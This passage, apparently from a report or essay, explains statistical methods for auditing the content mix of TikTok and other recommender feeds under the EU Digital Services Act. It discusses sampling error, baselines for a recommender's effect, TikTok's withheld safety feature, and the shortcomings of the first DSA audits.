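| True share | Model's specificity | Human labels alone | With model, $\lambda$ = 1 | With model, best $\lambda$ |
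|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | ±0.61 | ±0.97 | ±0.54 |
| 2% | 99.5% | ±0.61 | ±0.36 | ±0.34 |
| 30% | 95% | ±2.0 | ±1.1 | ±1.1 |

For a common category, a model with 95% specificity nearly halves the margin of error. For a category that makes up 2% of videos, the same model barely reduces it, because most of the videos it flags are false positives. An auditor who plans to save money by using a model should therefore test its specificity before deciding how many human labels to buy. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for that number and warns that planning as if model labels were as good as human ones leads to samples that are too small.

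These margins describe the 100,000 collected videos. A claim about all users must also include the error from sampling only some of them. The combined margin is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins, so with 200 users and a correlation of 0.1, a labelling margin of 0.54 and a user margin of 0.62 combine to about 0.82. In the television study, Broska and Howes found that the model's labels improved precision only slightly when human labels were spread over most broadcasts, because the remaining error came mainly from which broadcasts were in the sample. Spreading the labels was still better, since concentrating them in whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error when people labelled 5% of frames. The equivalent in a feed audit is to label a few videos from every user.

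If the users are donors with survey weights, the weights have to enter both terms of the formula, as in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026). Using one rectifier for everyone is no better than using one set of error rates. Mozer shows that if the model errs differently in two groups, a shared rectifier biases the comparison between them, and more human labels don't reduce the bias.

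### Categories that are rare

The categories that worry regulators most can make up a tiny share of a feed. *Blurring the Boundaries*, a study of eating disorder content on TikTok, found that its participants received an average of 5,871 videos in a month, of which 1.2% promoted eating disorders. A random sample of 2,000 impressions from such feeds would contain about 24 cases.

Stratified sampling finds more. The auditor divides the videos into groups, called strata, samples each separately, and combines the results:

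$$\hat S = \sum_h W_h\,\hat S_h$$

Here $W_h$ is stratum $h$'s proportion of all impressions and $\hat S_h$ is the category's share of the videos sampled from it. A model that is too inaccurate to estimate the share can still define useful strata. With 95% specificity and a true share of 2%, it flags 6,700 of the 100,000 videos, 1,800 of them correctly, and misses 200 cases among the remaining 93,300. If people label 1,000 videos from each stratum, they should find about 269 cases among the flagged videos and two among the rest. The estimate is 0.067 × 26.9% + 0.933 × 0.2%, or 2%, with a margin of 0.32 points. Labelling 2,000 videos at random gave a margin of 0.61 points.

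An auditor who oversamples must never publish the raw fraction, which here would be 13.6% (271 cases out of 2,000). The auditor also can't skip the videos that the model rejected, because the two cases found among them each add 0.09 points to the estimate and together account for more than half of the remaining uncertainty.

Pinterest goes further by selecting each post with a probability proportional to its views multiplied by a model's risk score, then weighting the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection. For three policy areas, this raised the fraction of rule-breaking posts in the sample by 6 to 11 times. Relying too heavily on the score makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using the score itself, because a few posts with very small chances of selection received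 very large weights.

If the sample contains no cases, a bootstrap gives an interval from zero to zero, because every resample also contains none. The chance of finding no cases in $n$ independent videos is $(1-S)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $S$ gives an upper bound of roughly $3/n$, known as the rule of three. If 300 independent videos contain no cases, the share is probably below 1%. But if the 300 videos came from 30 accounts with ten each, and videos from the same account had a correlation of 0.1, they would give only as much information as about 158 independent videos, and the bound would rise to 1.9%. If the labeller also missed half of all cases, the bound would double to about 3.8%.

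### Testing a share against a limit

Since the DSA doesn't say what share is too much, suppose that a regulator, or a platform's own commitment, set a limit of 7.5% for sad videos in teenagers' feeds. The usual test starts from the assumption that the platform complies and asks whether the data contradict it. With $L$ as the limit, the auditor calculates

$$z = \frac{\hat S - L}{SE}$$

and finds an excess if $z$ is above 1.645. Under this rule, a platform exactly at the limit would face a false finding 5% of the time. The audit of 200 users measured 8% with a standard error of 0.61 points, so $z$ is 0.5 ÷ 0.61 = 0.8, and there is no finding. An auditor who treated the 100,000 videos as independent would get 5.8 and report a clear breach.

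The data don't show that the platform complied either, because the highest plausible share is about 9% and would have to be under the limit. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) defines an "upper bound prevalence" for this purpose, which the true share has a 97.5% probability of not exceeding. The burden of proof matters because, with the same 8%, neither the regulator could show a breach nor the platform show that it kept its promise.

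If the true share really is 8%, an audit of this size would detect the excess only about 20% of the time. The number of independent videos needed to detect it 80% of the time is

$$n = \frac{(1.645 + 0.842)^2\,S(1-S)}{(S-L)^2}$$

which comes to about 18,200, or roughly 1,850 users with 500 videos each. If the true share were 10%, about 90 users would be enough. A regulator can therefore catch a gross excess cheaply, while a marginal one may cost more to prove than it is worth.

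A larger sample doesn't correct for a biased labeller. If the limit is 5%, the category with a true share of 2% and a reported share of 6.7% will appear to breach it, and collecting more videos will only make that false finding look more certain. The auditor should correct the share before testing it against the limit, and include the correction's uncertainty in the standard error.

Running many tests also produces false findings. Checking five categories in each of the EU's 27 countries means 135 tests, and if every share were exactly at its limit, about seven would appear to be breaches by chance. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which makes each breach harder to establish. The auditor could also choose the few most important comparisons in advance.

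A regulator may care more about whether a promised fix worked than about the share itself. Pinterest's system, which uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, can detect a change between two weeks equal to 5% to 6.5% of a policy area's usual level, so a 2% share would have to move by about 0.1 percentage points to be detected. Dobi and colleagues say that in many areas day-to-day movement comes more from ambiguous labelling decisions and shifts in what people post than from sampling error, so more labels alone won't remove it.

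The 5% in the standard test is a convention. A false finding could cost a platform a large fine and push it to suppress lawful videos. If a court later overturned the finding, the regulator's next case would be harder too. A missed breach, part of what the EU's audit rules call detection risk, leaves users with the same feed for another year, and the people with the most concentrated feeds bear most of the harm. If $C_f$ is the cost of acting against a platform that complied and $C_m$ the cost of failing to act against one that didn't, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a breach is above

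$$\frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}$$

If a wrongful fine is 19 times as bad as a missed breach, the regulator should be 95% sure of a breach before imposing a fine. If needlessly demanding more data from the platform is only a quarter as bad as a missed breach, a 20% probability is enough to justify the demand. The probability of a breach also depends on how likely one was before the audit, which the two sides will dispute too, so the test's 5% error rate doesn't give it directly. In the example of 8% against a limit of 7.5%, a regulator would have good reason to ask TikTok for its logs but too little evidence for a fine.

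## Separating the recommender's effect from supply and user choice

A regulator can measure a category's share of a feed precisely, correct it for labelling errors, and still not know how the recommender affected it. Suppose that, on average, 30% of the videos in the feeds of a group of 16-year-olds are sad. That share depends on how many sad videos people uploaded, how the recommender ranked them against other candidates, and whether the teenagers kept watching them. The 30% figure doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

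To isolate the recommender's part, an auditor has to compare these feeds with the ones the same teenagers would have received from a different system. Let $S(r,b)$ be the share that recommender $r$ delivers to users who react to videos according to habits $b$. The effect of the current recommender, $r_1$, relative to an alternative, $r_0$, is

$$\Delta = S(r_1, b) - S(r_0, b)$$

The habits are a rule for reacting rather than a list of reactions, because other videos would have drawn other reactions. Nobody can observe one person under both systems at once, so the auditor substitutes a baseline for $S(r_0,b)$. Different baselines give very different answers, as these invented figures show:

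| Baseline | Sad share | Gap from 30% |
|---|---|---|
| All uploads from the same weeks | 12% | 18 points |
| The teenagers' own feeds with profiling switched off | 8% | 22 points |
| New accounts | 4% | 26 points |
| Accounts with the same history that now skip sad videos | 10% | 20 points |
| Similar teenagers to whom the platform randomly gave stronger dispersion | 24% | 6 points |

An auditor who reports that the recommender "added" 18 points, or 26, therefore has to state the comparison too.

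### Uploads and rival platforms

A topic's share of uploads is the obvious measure of supply. In the hour of posts that Steel and colleagues collected, the share of views for videos about Palestinian protest was only about an eighth of their share of uploads. Suppression could explain the gap, but the videos may also have come from accounts with few followers, or viewers may have swiped past them.

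A recommender is also supposed to depart from the upload mix, since most uploads interest almost nobody. And the upload mix isn't independent of the recommender, because creators copy whatever gets views. Suppose sad videos are 10% of uploads and 20% of views, and creators respond by posting more of them until they are 20% of uploads as well. Comparing the two shares would no longer show that the recommender favours sad videos, although they still make up 20% of views.

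Another way to judge supply is to look at a rival platform. The best-known attempt, *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023), from the Network Contagion Research Institute at Rutgers University, counted posts carrying the same hashtags on Instagram and TikTok. The institute wanted to know whether TikTok, then wholly owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, treated subjects sensitive to the Chinese government differently. Instagram had about two posts for every one on TikTok on ordinary political and pop-culture topics, roughly in line with its larger number of users, but more than ten for every one on the China-sensitive topics.

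Newser gives some of the individual ratios. They can be divided by the 2.2 that the institute found for topics like #TaylorSwift, to show how far each one exceeds the ordinary gap:

| Hashtag | Instagram posts per TikTok post | Multiple of the ordinary ratio |
|---|---|---|
| #HongKongProtests | 206 | 94 |
| #TiananmenSquare | 57 | 26 |
| #DalaiLama | 56 | 25 |
| Uyghur hashtags (average) | 11 | 5 |

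The institute concluded that there was a strong possibility that TikTok promoted or demoted content according to the Chinese government's interests.

A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the baseline because the comparison ignored differences in the ages of the platforms and of their users. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* applied the point about platform age to Tibet, a subject on which Instagram had had seven more years to gather posts.

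Instagram's head start over TikTok explains only part of the gap, because it also applies to Taylor Swift and is already included in the ordinary ratio of 2.2. It distorts the comparison only for subjects that people mostly posted about in TikTok's early years and then dropped. The Hong Kong protests fit this well, since they peaked in 2019, when TikTok was still small. TikTok then withdrew from Hong Kong in July 2020, so the people most likely to use the hashtag could no longer post on TikTok. But even if Instagram had ten times as many people posting in 2019, the expected ratio would be about 10, and something else would have to explain the rest of the 206.

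Differences between users could explain part of the gap. Teenagers probably post less about a massacre in 1989 than their parents do, and Instagram's photo format may suit a quotation from the Dalai Lama better than TikTok's video. The two apps also draw users from different countries, since India has banned TikTok since 2020 and China blocks Instagram. The institute did not control for any of these differences. Instagram may also promote these subjects, in which case the gap would reflect Instagram's behavior as much as TikTok's.

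The institute replied that the method came from TikTok itself. On 13 November 2023, TikTok had answered accusations of anti-Israel bias with a published letter that compared hashtags on its platform with those on Instagram. The institute's report describes its analysis as a replication of that method. A speaker at a Canadian parliamentary hearing gave the same defence to someone who had called the study debunked, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. TikTok denied that the institute had used its method and said that comparing hashtags gives an inaccurate picture of a platform's activity. TikTok's own use of hashtag counts makes it awkward for the company to dismiss them, but it doesn't make them valid. If they are a poor measure, TikTok's letter was also weak evidence.

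A more basic problem for an audit of recommendations is that hashtag counts measure uploads. If TikTok deleted posts about Tibet, or creators expected deletion and didn't post about it, the count would fall without any change to the recommender. The count would look normal if TikTok left every post up but never recommended one.

The Network Contagion Research Institute later called the hashtag study preliminary and ran a follow-up that was closer to what users see. According to The Columbian, its analysts opened 24 new accounts across TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, posing as American teenagers, and searched for terms such as "Tiananmen", "Tibet" and "Uyghur". TikTok returned less content critical of China than the other two. The follow-up also compared the videos with their likes and comments, and found that TikTok showed a high proportion of pro-government videos even though users engaged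 more with critical ones. Engagement on the same platform is a better baseline than another platform's hashtags because the users are the same. But the analysts collected search results, from which we can infer little about the For You feed, and likes and comments leave out watch time. The evidence of a skew in TikTok's search results is better than the hashtag evidence, but neither establishes who or what caused the skew.

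### Profiling switched off, and accounts with no past

Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and around the world. This feed is a convenient baseline for an auditor in the EU, since the same person can use both it and the personalized feed on the same phone.

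Auditors could ask volunteers to switch profiling off in weeks the auditor picks at random, then compare each person's feed with profiling on and off. Comparing people who have already switched it off with people who haven't would be a mistake, because few people change such settings and those who do are likely to be unusual.

Comparing the personalised feed with the unprofiled one would still measure only the effect of personalisation, not that of the whole recommender. The unprofiled feed relies on popularity, and videos become popular largely because the personalised feed has shown them to many people, so some of the personalised feed's effect is present in both. If TikTok raised the share of political videos by five percentage points in everybody's feed, both versions would include the increase and the difference between them would not show it.

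New accounts have the same blind spot, but they are easy to run. In the cloning study by Kaplan and colleagues, some accounts searched for a topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on that topic in the feed. Others started with no history and skipped everything after two seconds or less. After 200 videos the feeds looked like this:

| Topic | Accounts that watched it | New accounts that skipped everything | Ratio |
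|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 25 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 30 |

The ratio for betting is a poor guide to how strongly TikTok reacts to an interest in betting, because its baseline is only three videos out of 200. The 95% interval for that baseline is about 0.5% to 4.3%, so the ratio could be anywhere from 10 to nearly 90, even before allowing for the similarity between videos in the same feed. The differences, at 36 to 43 points, are much more reliable. Both cooking shares are somewhat underestimated, since the team's model found only 79% of the cooking videos that people had identified, but this largely cancels out in the ratio because it affects both accounts.

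Skipping every video is also a signal to the recommender, so these baseline feeds, like those of the gaming accounts that skipped food videos, may contain less of the skipped topics than an indifferent user's feed would.

### Accounts with the same past

New and established accounts differ in their entire watch history. Researchers can remove that difference by giving several accounts the same history and then making them behave differently.

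*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) used real people's viewing histories to separate the recommender's effect from user choice. The researchers chose 125 viewers from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing was recorded between October 2021 and December 2022. Of the 125, 32 watched almost only centrist news channels and 93 watched varying amounts of far-right ones. Far-right histories made up only about 1% of the sample they were drawn from, so the researchers deliberately oversampled them.

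For each viewer, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos that the person had watched. One bot then carried on with the person's next 60 videos. The other three stopped imitating and followed a rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another took a random suggestion from the sidebar's top 30, and the last took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers gave each channel a partisanship score and calculated

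$$\text{preference} = y_{\text{user}} - y_{\text{rule}}$$

where each $y$ is the average score of the videos a bot watched in the second half. A positive result means that the person went further than the recommendations would have taken them.

The result was positive for all three rules. It was small for centrist viewers and grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. When bots that started with the most partisan histories followed the recommender, they moved towards the centre, and videos didn't become more extreme the longer a bot followed the suggestions. In a further experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to moderate news. Far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, whether the bot had watched 30 or 120 far-right videos before switching. They lasted longer on the homepage, especially after the 120-video history.

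The study is strong evidence against the claim that YouTube was pushing people to political extremes in those years. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019, so the study can't rule out that the earlier version did this. The result is also consistent with older audits in which bots that blindly followed recommendations received ideologically biased videos, because a recommendation can be more partisan than the average viewer would choose and still less partisan than a particular viewer.

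A weakness of the bot experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues is that YouTube had already recommended some of the videos in people's viewing histories. If its recommendations had drawn someone towards the far right over the previous year, Hosseinmardi and colleagues would count the outcome as that person's preference. The bots measure only what the recommender does next for someone with a given history, not how the person acquired that history.

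The method has to change for a short-video feed. YouTube viewers on a computer choose videos from a sidebar, a search page or a link, so a bot can replay their choices. TikTok users make no comparable choice, so an auditor can copy a donor's history into several accounts but can't replay the donor's next 60 videos through the feed. Instead, each account has to follow a different rule for reacting to whatever videos arrive.

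Kaplan and colleagues worked out how to do the copying and published their method in May 2026 in the proceedings of ICWSM, an academic conference on social media. TikTok's app sends the company's servers messages about what an account watched and skipped. The team recorded the messages from one account, altered them to look as if they came from a new one, and sent them without playing any videos. TikTok rejects messages without a valid signature computed from their contents, so the team used a copy of the real app, running on a simulated phone, to sign each one.

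They checked the method with an account that had watched cooking videos in its feed. They copied its history into four clones, set up three accounts with no history, and asked TikTok for each account's next 200 videos without reporting any viewing, so that the check didn't change the feeds. All four clones received far more cooking videos than the accounts with no history, and the team found no significant difference between the clones and the original. That is good evidence that the history carried over, though not that the copies are exact. If a third of the videos were about cooking, two feeds of 200 could differ by 12 percentage points without reaching significance at the 99% level the team used. The method also can't copy searches, so the clones in the main experiment lacked the 25 search results the original accounts had watched.

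The team cloned accounts to test how recommendations would have changed if the same user had reacted differently. In a trial with cooking, accounts that kept watching got 30.5% cooking over the next 200 videos, accounts that skipped it got 16%, and accounts that marked it "Not Interested" got 4.75%, about the same as accounts with no history. The main experiment repeated the comparison five times per topic. In a third round of 200 videos, one clone of each kind of rejecting account went back to watching the topic while its twin continued to reject it. The team counted a relapse when the clone that went back to watching received significantly more of the topic than its twin.

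| Topic | Marking beat skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

According to the paper's summary, feeds fill up again once accounts stop indicating disinterest. This slightly overstates the result, because the accounts in the experiment also went back to watching every video on the topic. Someone who marks fitness videos "Not Interested" for a week and then just stops marking them might get a different result, but nobody tested that.

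The study could have tested whether the feed or the renewed watching caused the relapses by adding a clone with no interest in the topic that started watching it in the third round. If the topic filled the relapsing account's feed faster than the newcomer's, TikTok would still be using the interest the user had tried to drop. If it filled both feeds at the same speed, the relapse would be ordinary personalisation. The team already had clones of the accounts with no history, so adding this test would take little extra work. Real users may also escape a topic more easily than these accounts did, because the accounts never took up another interest to replace the one they were rejecting.

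These tests vary the user's habits and hold the recommender fixed. They show how much a user can reduce the share of a given type of content in their feed, and with how much effort, which is useful when a platform argues that people control their own feeds. They can't show what another recommender would have delivered, because outsiders can't switch to one.

### Withholding a feature at random

The platform can divide its users at random, give one group a changed recommender, and compare the groups' feeds. Random assignment makes the groups alike in age, tastes and past viewing, apart from chance differences, and both groups draw on the same uploads. The average difference between their feeds therefore estimates $\Delta$, which includes any effect the change had on users' own behaviour. Companies call this an A/B test. When they release a change to nearly everyone and keep a small group on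 the old version, the small group is called a holdout.

TikTok reportedly ran such an experiment on the safeguard that matters in the EU's case. In 2021 it changed its recommender to break up runs of potentially harmful videos, but withheld the change from a randomly chosen 10% of US users, about 15 million people, including minors. That December it announced that it was testing ways to avoid recommending clusters of similar videos. It did not disclose the holdout, according to the letter that Senator Blackburn's office published. Carville reported that the sealed company document behind the story, which also reviewed the 16-year-old's feed, describes the decision as "a delicate balance across safety and the ability to measure impact" on daily active users and other core metrics.

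The size of the group fits that purpose better than it fits a test of safety. Suppose individual users' shares of sad videos have a standard deviation of 8.6 points, as in the earlier example of an 8% share. To detect a difference of $\delta$ between two equal groups 80% of the time, with the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

users. For half a point that is about 4,600 people. Showing that a safeguard had cut the proportion of users with very concentrated feeds from 1% to 0.8% would take about 35,000. But detecting a change of a tenth of a point in the proportion of users who open the app each day, if half of them normally do, takes about 3.9 million. Companies care about engagement effects that small, and a holdout of 15 million would find them easily.

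According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, the test ran for up to a year, and the internal document recommended cutting the holdout to under 1% of users and the duration to seven days. The document noted that even a 1% holdout would leave at least 1.8 million Americans without the update. A former leader of a TikTok safety team told Bloomberg that such tests are common but that this one was too large and should have excluded minors and suicide videos. TikTok says the test was routine and that it has since refined its testing.

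A seven-day limit protects people but provides less information. Rabbit holes are thought to build up over weeks, so a safeguard might look useless after seven days and valuable after 60. An auditor might reasonably prefer testing a few thousand adults for two months to testing two million people for a week, with a rule for stopping early if the holdout's feeds become much worse.

The existing results could help settle a dispute now before a New York court. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Letitia James, accuses TikTok in an amended complaint of giving people in such tests a product "made less safe by design". TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users in its tests stay on the original version, but denied that this makes the platform less safe for them. If the holdout received more and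 longer runs of harmful videos than everyone else, the safeguard worked, and 15 million people went without a protection that TikTok knew how to provide. If the groups' feeds were alike, leaving people out did them little harm because the safeguard did little good, and TikTok would struggle to present the safeguard to a regulator as effective.

Both groups used the same recommender apart from the safeguard, so comparing them can't show how much sad content the recommender as a whole adds. The groups could also affect each other. If people in the holdout watched more sad videos, they helped make those videos popular, which could have put more of them into the protected group's feeds and made the safeguard look less effective than it was. The experiment estimates an average over millions of people, so it can't show what the 16-year-old's feed would have contained with the safeguard on.

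New York also alleges a different kind of experiment, described in Novak Jones (2026), *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*. In 2023, TikTok allegedly gave thousands of users who tried to reset their recommendations a button that did nothing, then compared them with users whose button worked to see the effect on time spent in the app and on advertising revenue. A product manager objected internally that a placebo group "completely conflicts" with a feature meant to give users control.

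The alleged design is excellent as a measurement. People who ask for a reset are probably unhappier with their feeds than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would mix up the button's effect with the reasons for pressing it. Comparing only people who pressed it avoids this. But the design requires deceiving users, some of them children, when they are trying to get away from something. Auditors can use cloned accounts to answer much the same question about the feed without involving anybody, though this can't show how a real person responds to the change.

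In an August 2026 letter, Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal asked TikTok 13 questions that covered much of what an auditor would need. They asked for the experiment's start and end dates, how many users and how many minors of each age were in each group, how TikTok selected them, and every metric it used to judge the outcome. They also asked for the complete results on the safeguard's effect on repetitive harmful content, including any differences between the groups. Other questions covered whether TikTok assessed the risks beforehand, which protections it has withheld from control groups since 2019, and whether it still runs such tests on American minors. The senators gave TikTok until 1 September to reply.

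The questions explicitly cover metrics such as watch time, session length and revenue, but not the definition of harmful repetitive content or the distribution of runs across users. If TikTok had recorded only engagement, it could fully answer the question on effectiveness without providing any measurement of the feed. An auditor should therefore ask for the impression logs of a random sample from each group and label the videos without knowing which group they came from. The auditor should then compare the groups' longest runs and the proportion of users above a threshold, week by week from the day of assignment.

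## Risk assessments and independent audits under the EU Digital Services Act

An auditor hired under the DSA can already ask a platform for logs like these. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for the yearly audits. Auditors can access personal data and testing environments. The platform must also give them the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, along with all past and present measurements of the related indicators. If TikTok tracks the share of sad videos in teenagers' feeds for that purpose, its auditor is entitled to the figures. But the rules on audit methods don't require TikTok to track that share or the auditor to calculate it.

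### What auditors have to establish

Auditors must reach their conclusions with a "reasonable level of assurance", which means high but not absolute confidence. They first estimate the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion, which has three parts. Inherent risk comes from the service itself, for example from a video app having many child users. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss an error in what it tells the auditor, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. An auditor can't change the app or the platform's checks, but can lower detection risk with better tests and samples.

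The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, in words or numbers, above which an error would reasonably affect the conclusion. Suppose TikTok told its auditor that dispersion keeps mental health videos to 10% of teenagers' feeds, and the auditor decided that an error of one percentage point would matter. The earlier sample of 200 users with 500 videos each would measure a 10% share to within about 1.3 points, so the auditor would need more users. With a threshold of three points, the same sample would be large enough.

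The rules define a test as a measurement, experiment or other check, including checks of algorithms. Their preamble mentions simulated environments, digital logs and scraping data from the live service, so an auditor could run test accounts. Auditors must always test the platform's internal controls. They must also test whether the platform actually meets an obligation, but only if they have reasonable doubts or consider such a test necessary.

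Any samples auditors use must be representative of the whole audited period and, where relevant, account for personalisation and for groups such as minors. The audit report must justify the sample's size and method. According to the preamble, an auditor should, for example, sample from the different groups of users that personalisation creates, or state the margin of error and explain why it is acceptable. Following this advice for a recommender would bring an auditor close to estimating a content mix.

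The rules on risk mitigation come closest to requiring auditors to measure what a feed recommends. Auditors must assess whether a platform's measures are effective, partly by comparing how the platform addressed each risk before and after it introduced them. If the risk is repeated exposure to sad videos, the obvious comparison is how much repeated exposure users had before and after. But the wording doesn't clearly rule out comparing the platform's written procedures from the two periods instead.

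### How TikTok rated its own rabbit holes

TikTok and its critics agree about some risks of its recommendations. According to Isola, TikTok's 2025 risk assessment acknowledges that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing of what it calls Concentrated Content may harm well-being even when every video follows TikTok's rules.

TikTok's main safeguard is dispersion. Chapman and Steinberg list the themes TikTok says it disperses, which are borderline extreme dieting and fitness, nudity and sexual activity, and mental health narratives. TikTok doesn't say how many similar videos it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Changing the limit can be sensible because trends change, but an outsider can't check whether TikTok kept to it without knowing what it was in each month.

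TikTok then rates the risk by severity and probability, before and after its safeguards. It groups Concentrated Content with extended use, social comparison and dangerous online challenges in a category called Online Engagement Risks, and rates the category as a whole. Before mitigation, the category has a severity of "Medium-High" and a probability of "Likely", which TikTok combines into an overall "Medium-High". After mitigation, the remaining risk is "Medium". Because the rating covers the whole category, a reader can't tell whether dispersion contributed to the improvement. The screen-time tools or progress on dangerous challenges, for example, could have lowered the rating even if dispersion had no effect.

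The evidence for "Medium" includes the removal counts that Isola criticises. According to these counts, which Chapman and Steinberg quote, TikTok removed 20,766 videos under its suicide and self-harm policy and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges, following user reports, from the third quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. The counts don't measure whether dispersion works, because it applies to videos that TikTok leaves up.

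TikTok could fairly answer that the rating covers the whole category and that removals are relevant evidence about dangerous challenges, but then the rating shows little about rabbit holes. Removal counts are weak evidence even for forbidden videos. They could rise because people uploaded more such videos, because users reported more, or because moderators accepted a larger share of reports, and TikTok doesn't say how many people watched the videos before removal.

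By March 2025, 2,619,937 people in the EU had used TikTok's filters to block hashtags or keywords. TikTok has at least 45 million monthly users there, so this is under 6% of them. The figure doesn't measure whether the filters changed what people saw in their feeds.

TikTok knows how to measure such effects. An expert for the plaintiffs in the American lawsuits reports that the company A/B tested its screen-time tools and found that they cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. The risk assessment would be far more informative if TikTok had published a comparable result for dispersion, such as the longest run of mental health videos with and without dispersion. TikTok could have used the 2021 holdout to measure this.

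*From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, also found no substantive progress in how platforms assessed election risks in the reports they published in November 2025.

### What the published audits covered

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, a review for the DSA Observatory, reports that 19 providers published audits at the end of 2024. In TikTok's first audit, KPMG did not assess compliance with the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks because the Commission was already investigating it. EY skipped 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook for the same reason. It argued that the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence, so it couldn't be sure its own evidence was sufficient.

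Holznagel finds no exception of this kind in the DSA. He also notes that EY said Facebook had cooperated fully, so a lack of cooperation can't explain the gaps. The consultancy FTI Consulting faced the same situation at X and audited the risk duties anyway. It reported seeing no evidence that X had carried out its assessments "in a robust and effective way".

X had a different auditor, BDO, for the following period. *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements from 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, no relevant event had occurred, so BDO checked only the design of X's processes. It gave no conclusion on the remaining 10, including the main duties on risk assessment and mitigation, because of the Commission's proceedings.

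BDO's overall opinion was "Negative", but it said the opinion would have been "Positive with comments" without those ten gaps. The audit rules reserve a negative conclusion for when the auditor is reasonably sure that the platform broke an obligation, and call for an explanation when the auditor can't reach a conclusion. A journalist counting negative opinions would therefore record a failure at X where BDO had reported missing evidence.

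BDO reached a positive conclusion on X's protection of minors. Its listed steps included confirming that X had assessed the risks to minors in its 2023 risk assessment. BDO also checked age restrictions and advertising settings. However, X's own risk assessment is weak support for the conclusion, because BDO gave no opinion on whether X assesses risks properly.

### How auditors checked recommenders

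The audits contain more about two narrower duties. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language and let users change any options on offer. Article 38 adds the version without profiling. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined four of the first audits, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compared the methods used for six platforms. With BDO's later audit added, the approaches differed widely:

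| Platform and auditor | How the auditor checked these duties |
|---|---|
| YouTube, EY | Inspected code, and recommendations before and after changing the settings |
| Facebook, EY | Questioned managers, read documentation and looked for the options in the app |
| TikTok, KPMG | Walked through the controls and inspected their design and implementation |
| X, FTI Consulting | Read public and internal documents, and cut back planned tests because it lacked experts |
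| X, BDO | Questioned staff, read documentation and looked at the "For You" and "Following" tabs |

EY's work on YouTube came closest to measuring a feed because it examined what the recommender produced. But the published report gives no figure for how much the recommendations changed, so a setting that influenced the feed could have replaced two videos in a hundred or sixty.

TikTok's options probably worked when KPMG examined them, but KPMG couldn't confirm that they had worked all year. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute, KPMG determined that the options altered the recommendations appropriately. Solarova and colleagues quote KPMG as saying that it couldn't determine this for "the entire Evaluation Period" because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its recommenders. TikTok therefore received a negative conclusion, while YouTube passed without published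 statistics. Solarova and colleagues consider this inconsistent. It also gives auditors a poor incentive, since the firm that was most open about its limits produced the worse result for its client.

Running paired test accounts each month, with the option on in one and off in the other, would solve KPMG's problem without relying on TikTok to document each update.

The audits don't share a definition of "main parameters". TikTok told KPMG that the term meant "broad categories of signals", which covered information about the user, the content and the interactions between them. Snap defined it as the primary factors determining what its recommenders produce, Pinterest largely repeated the law, and the audits of YouTube and X gave no definition. Under TikTok's definition, the company could double the weight of watch time, changing the mix in millions of feeds, and its description would still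 be accurate. The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants regulators, platforms and civil society groups to agree on shared definitions. That would make audits easier to compare, but even a full list of weights wouldn't show what share of a feed was about dieting.

Relying on a platform's own explanations for its recommendations is risky too. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that each video came with a clear explanation would have missed the error.

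The samples were also too small for auditing feeds. Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY typically checked 25 items when there were more than 250. That is reasonable for an automated yes-or-no control, such as whether a platform sends a receipt for each complaint, because software that works for 25 complaints will usually work for the rest. But if 2% of recommendations broke a promised limit, a random sample of 25 would include no violations 60% of the time. For a category that makes up 8% of a feed, a sample of 25 videos gives a margin of error of about 11 points.

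### The auditors' case for caution

EY, KPMG and Deloitte all stated limits on what they would say about algorithms. In its YouTube report, EY gives no opinion or assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" and says that algorithms may not always work as intended and may favour certain results. Holznagel replies that these are reasons to examine a recommender more closely. He also argues that research, press reports and open investigations give an auditor ample reason for doubt, and reasonable doubt makes tests compulsory.

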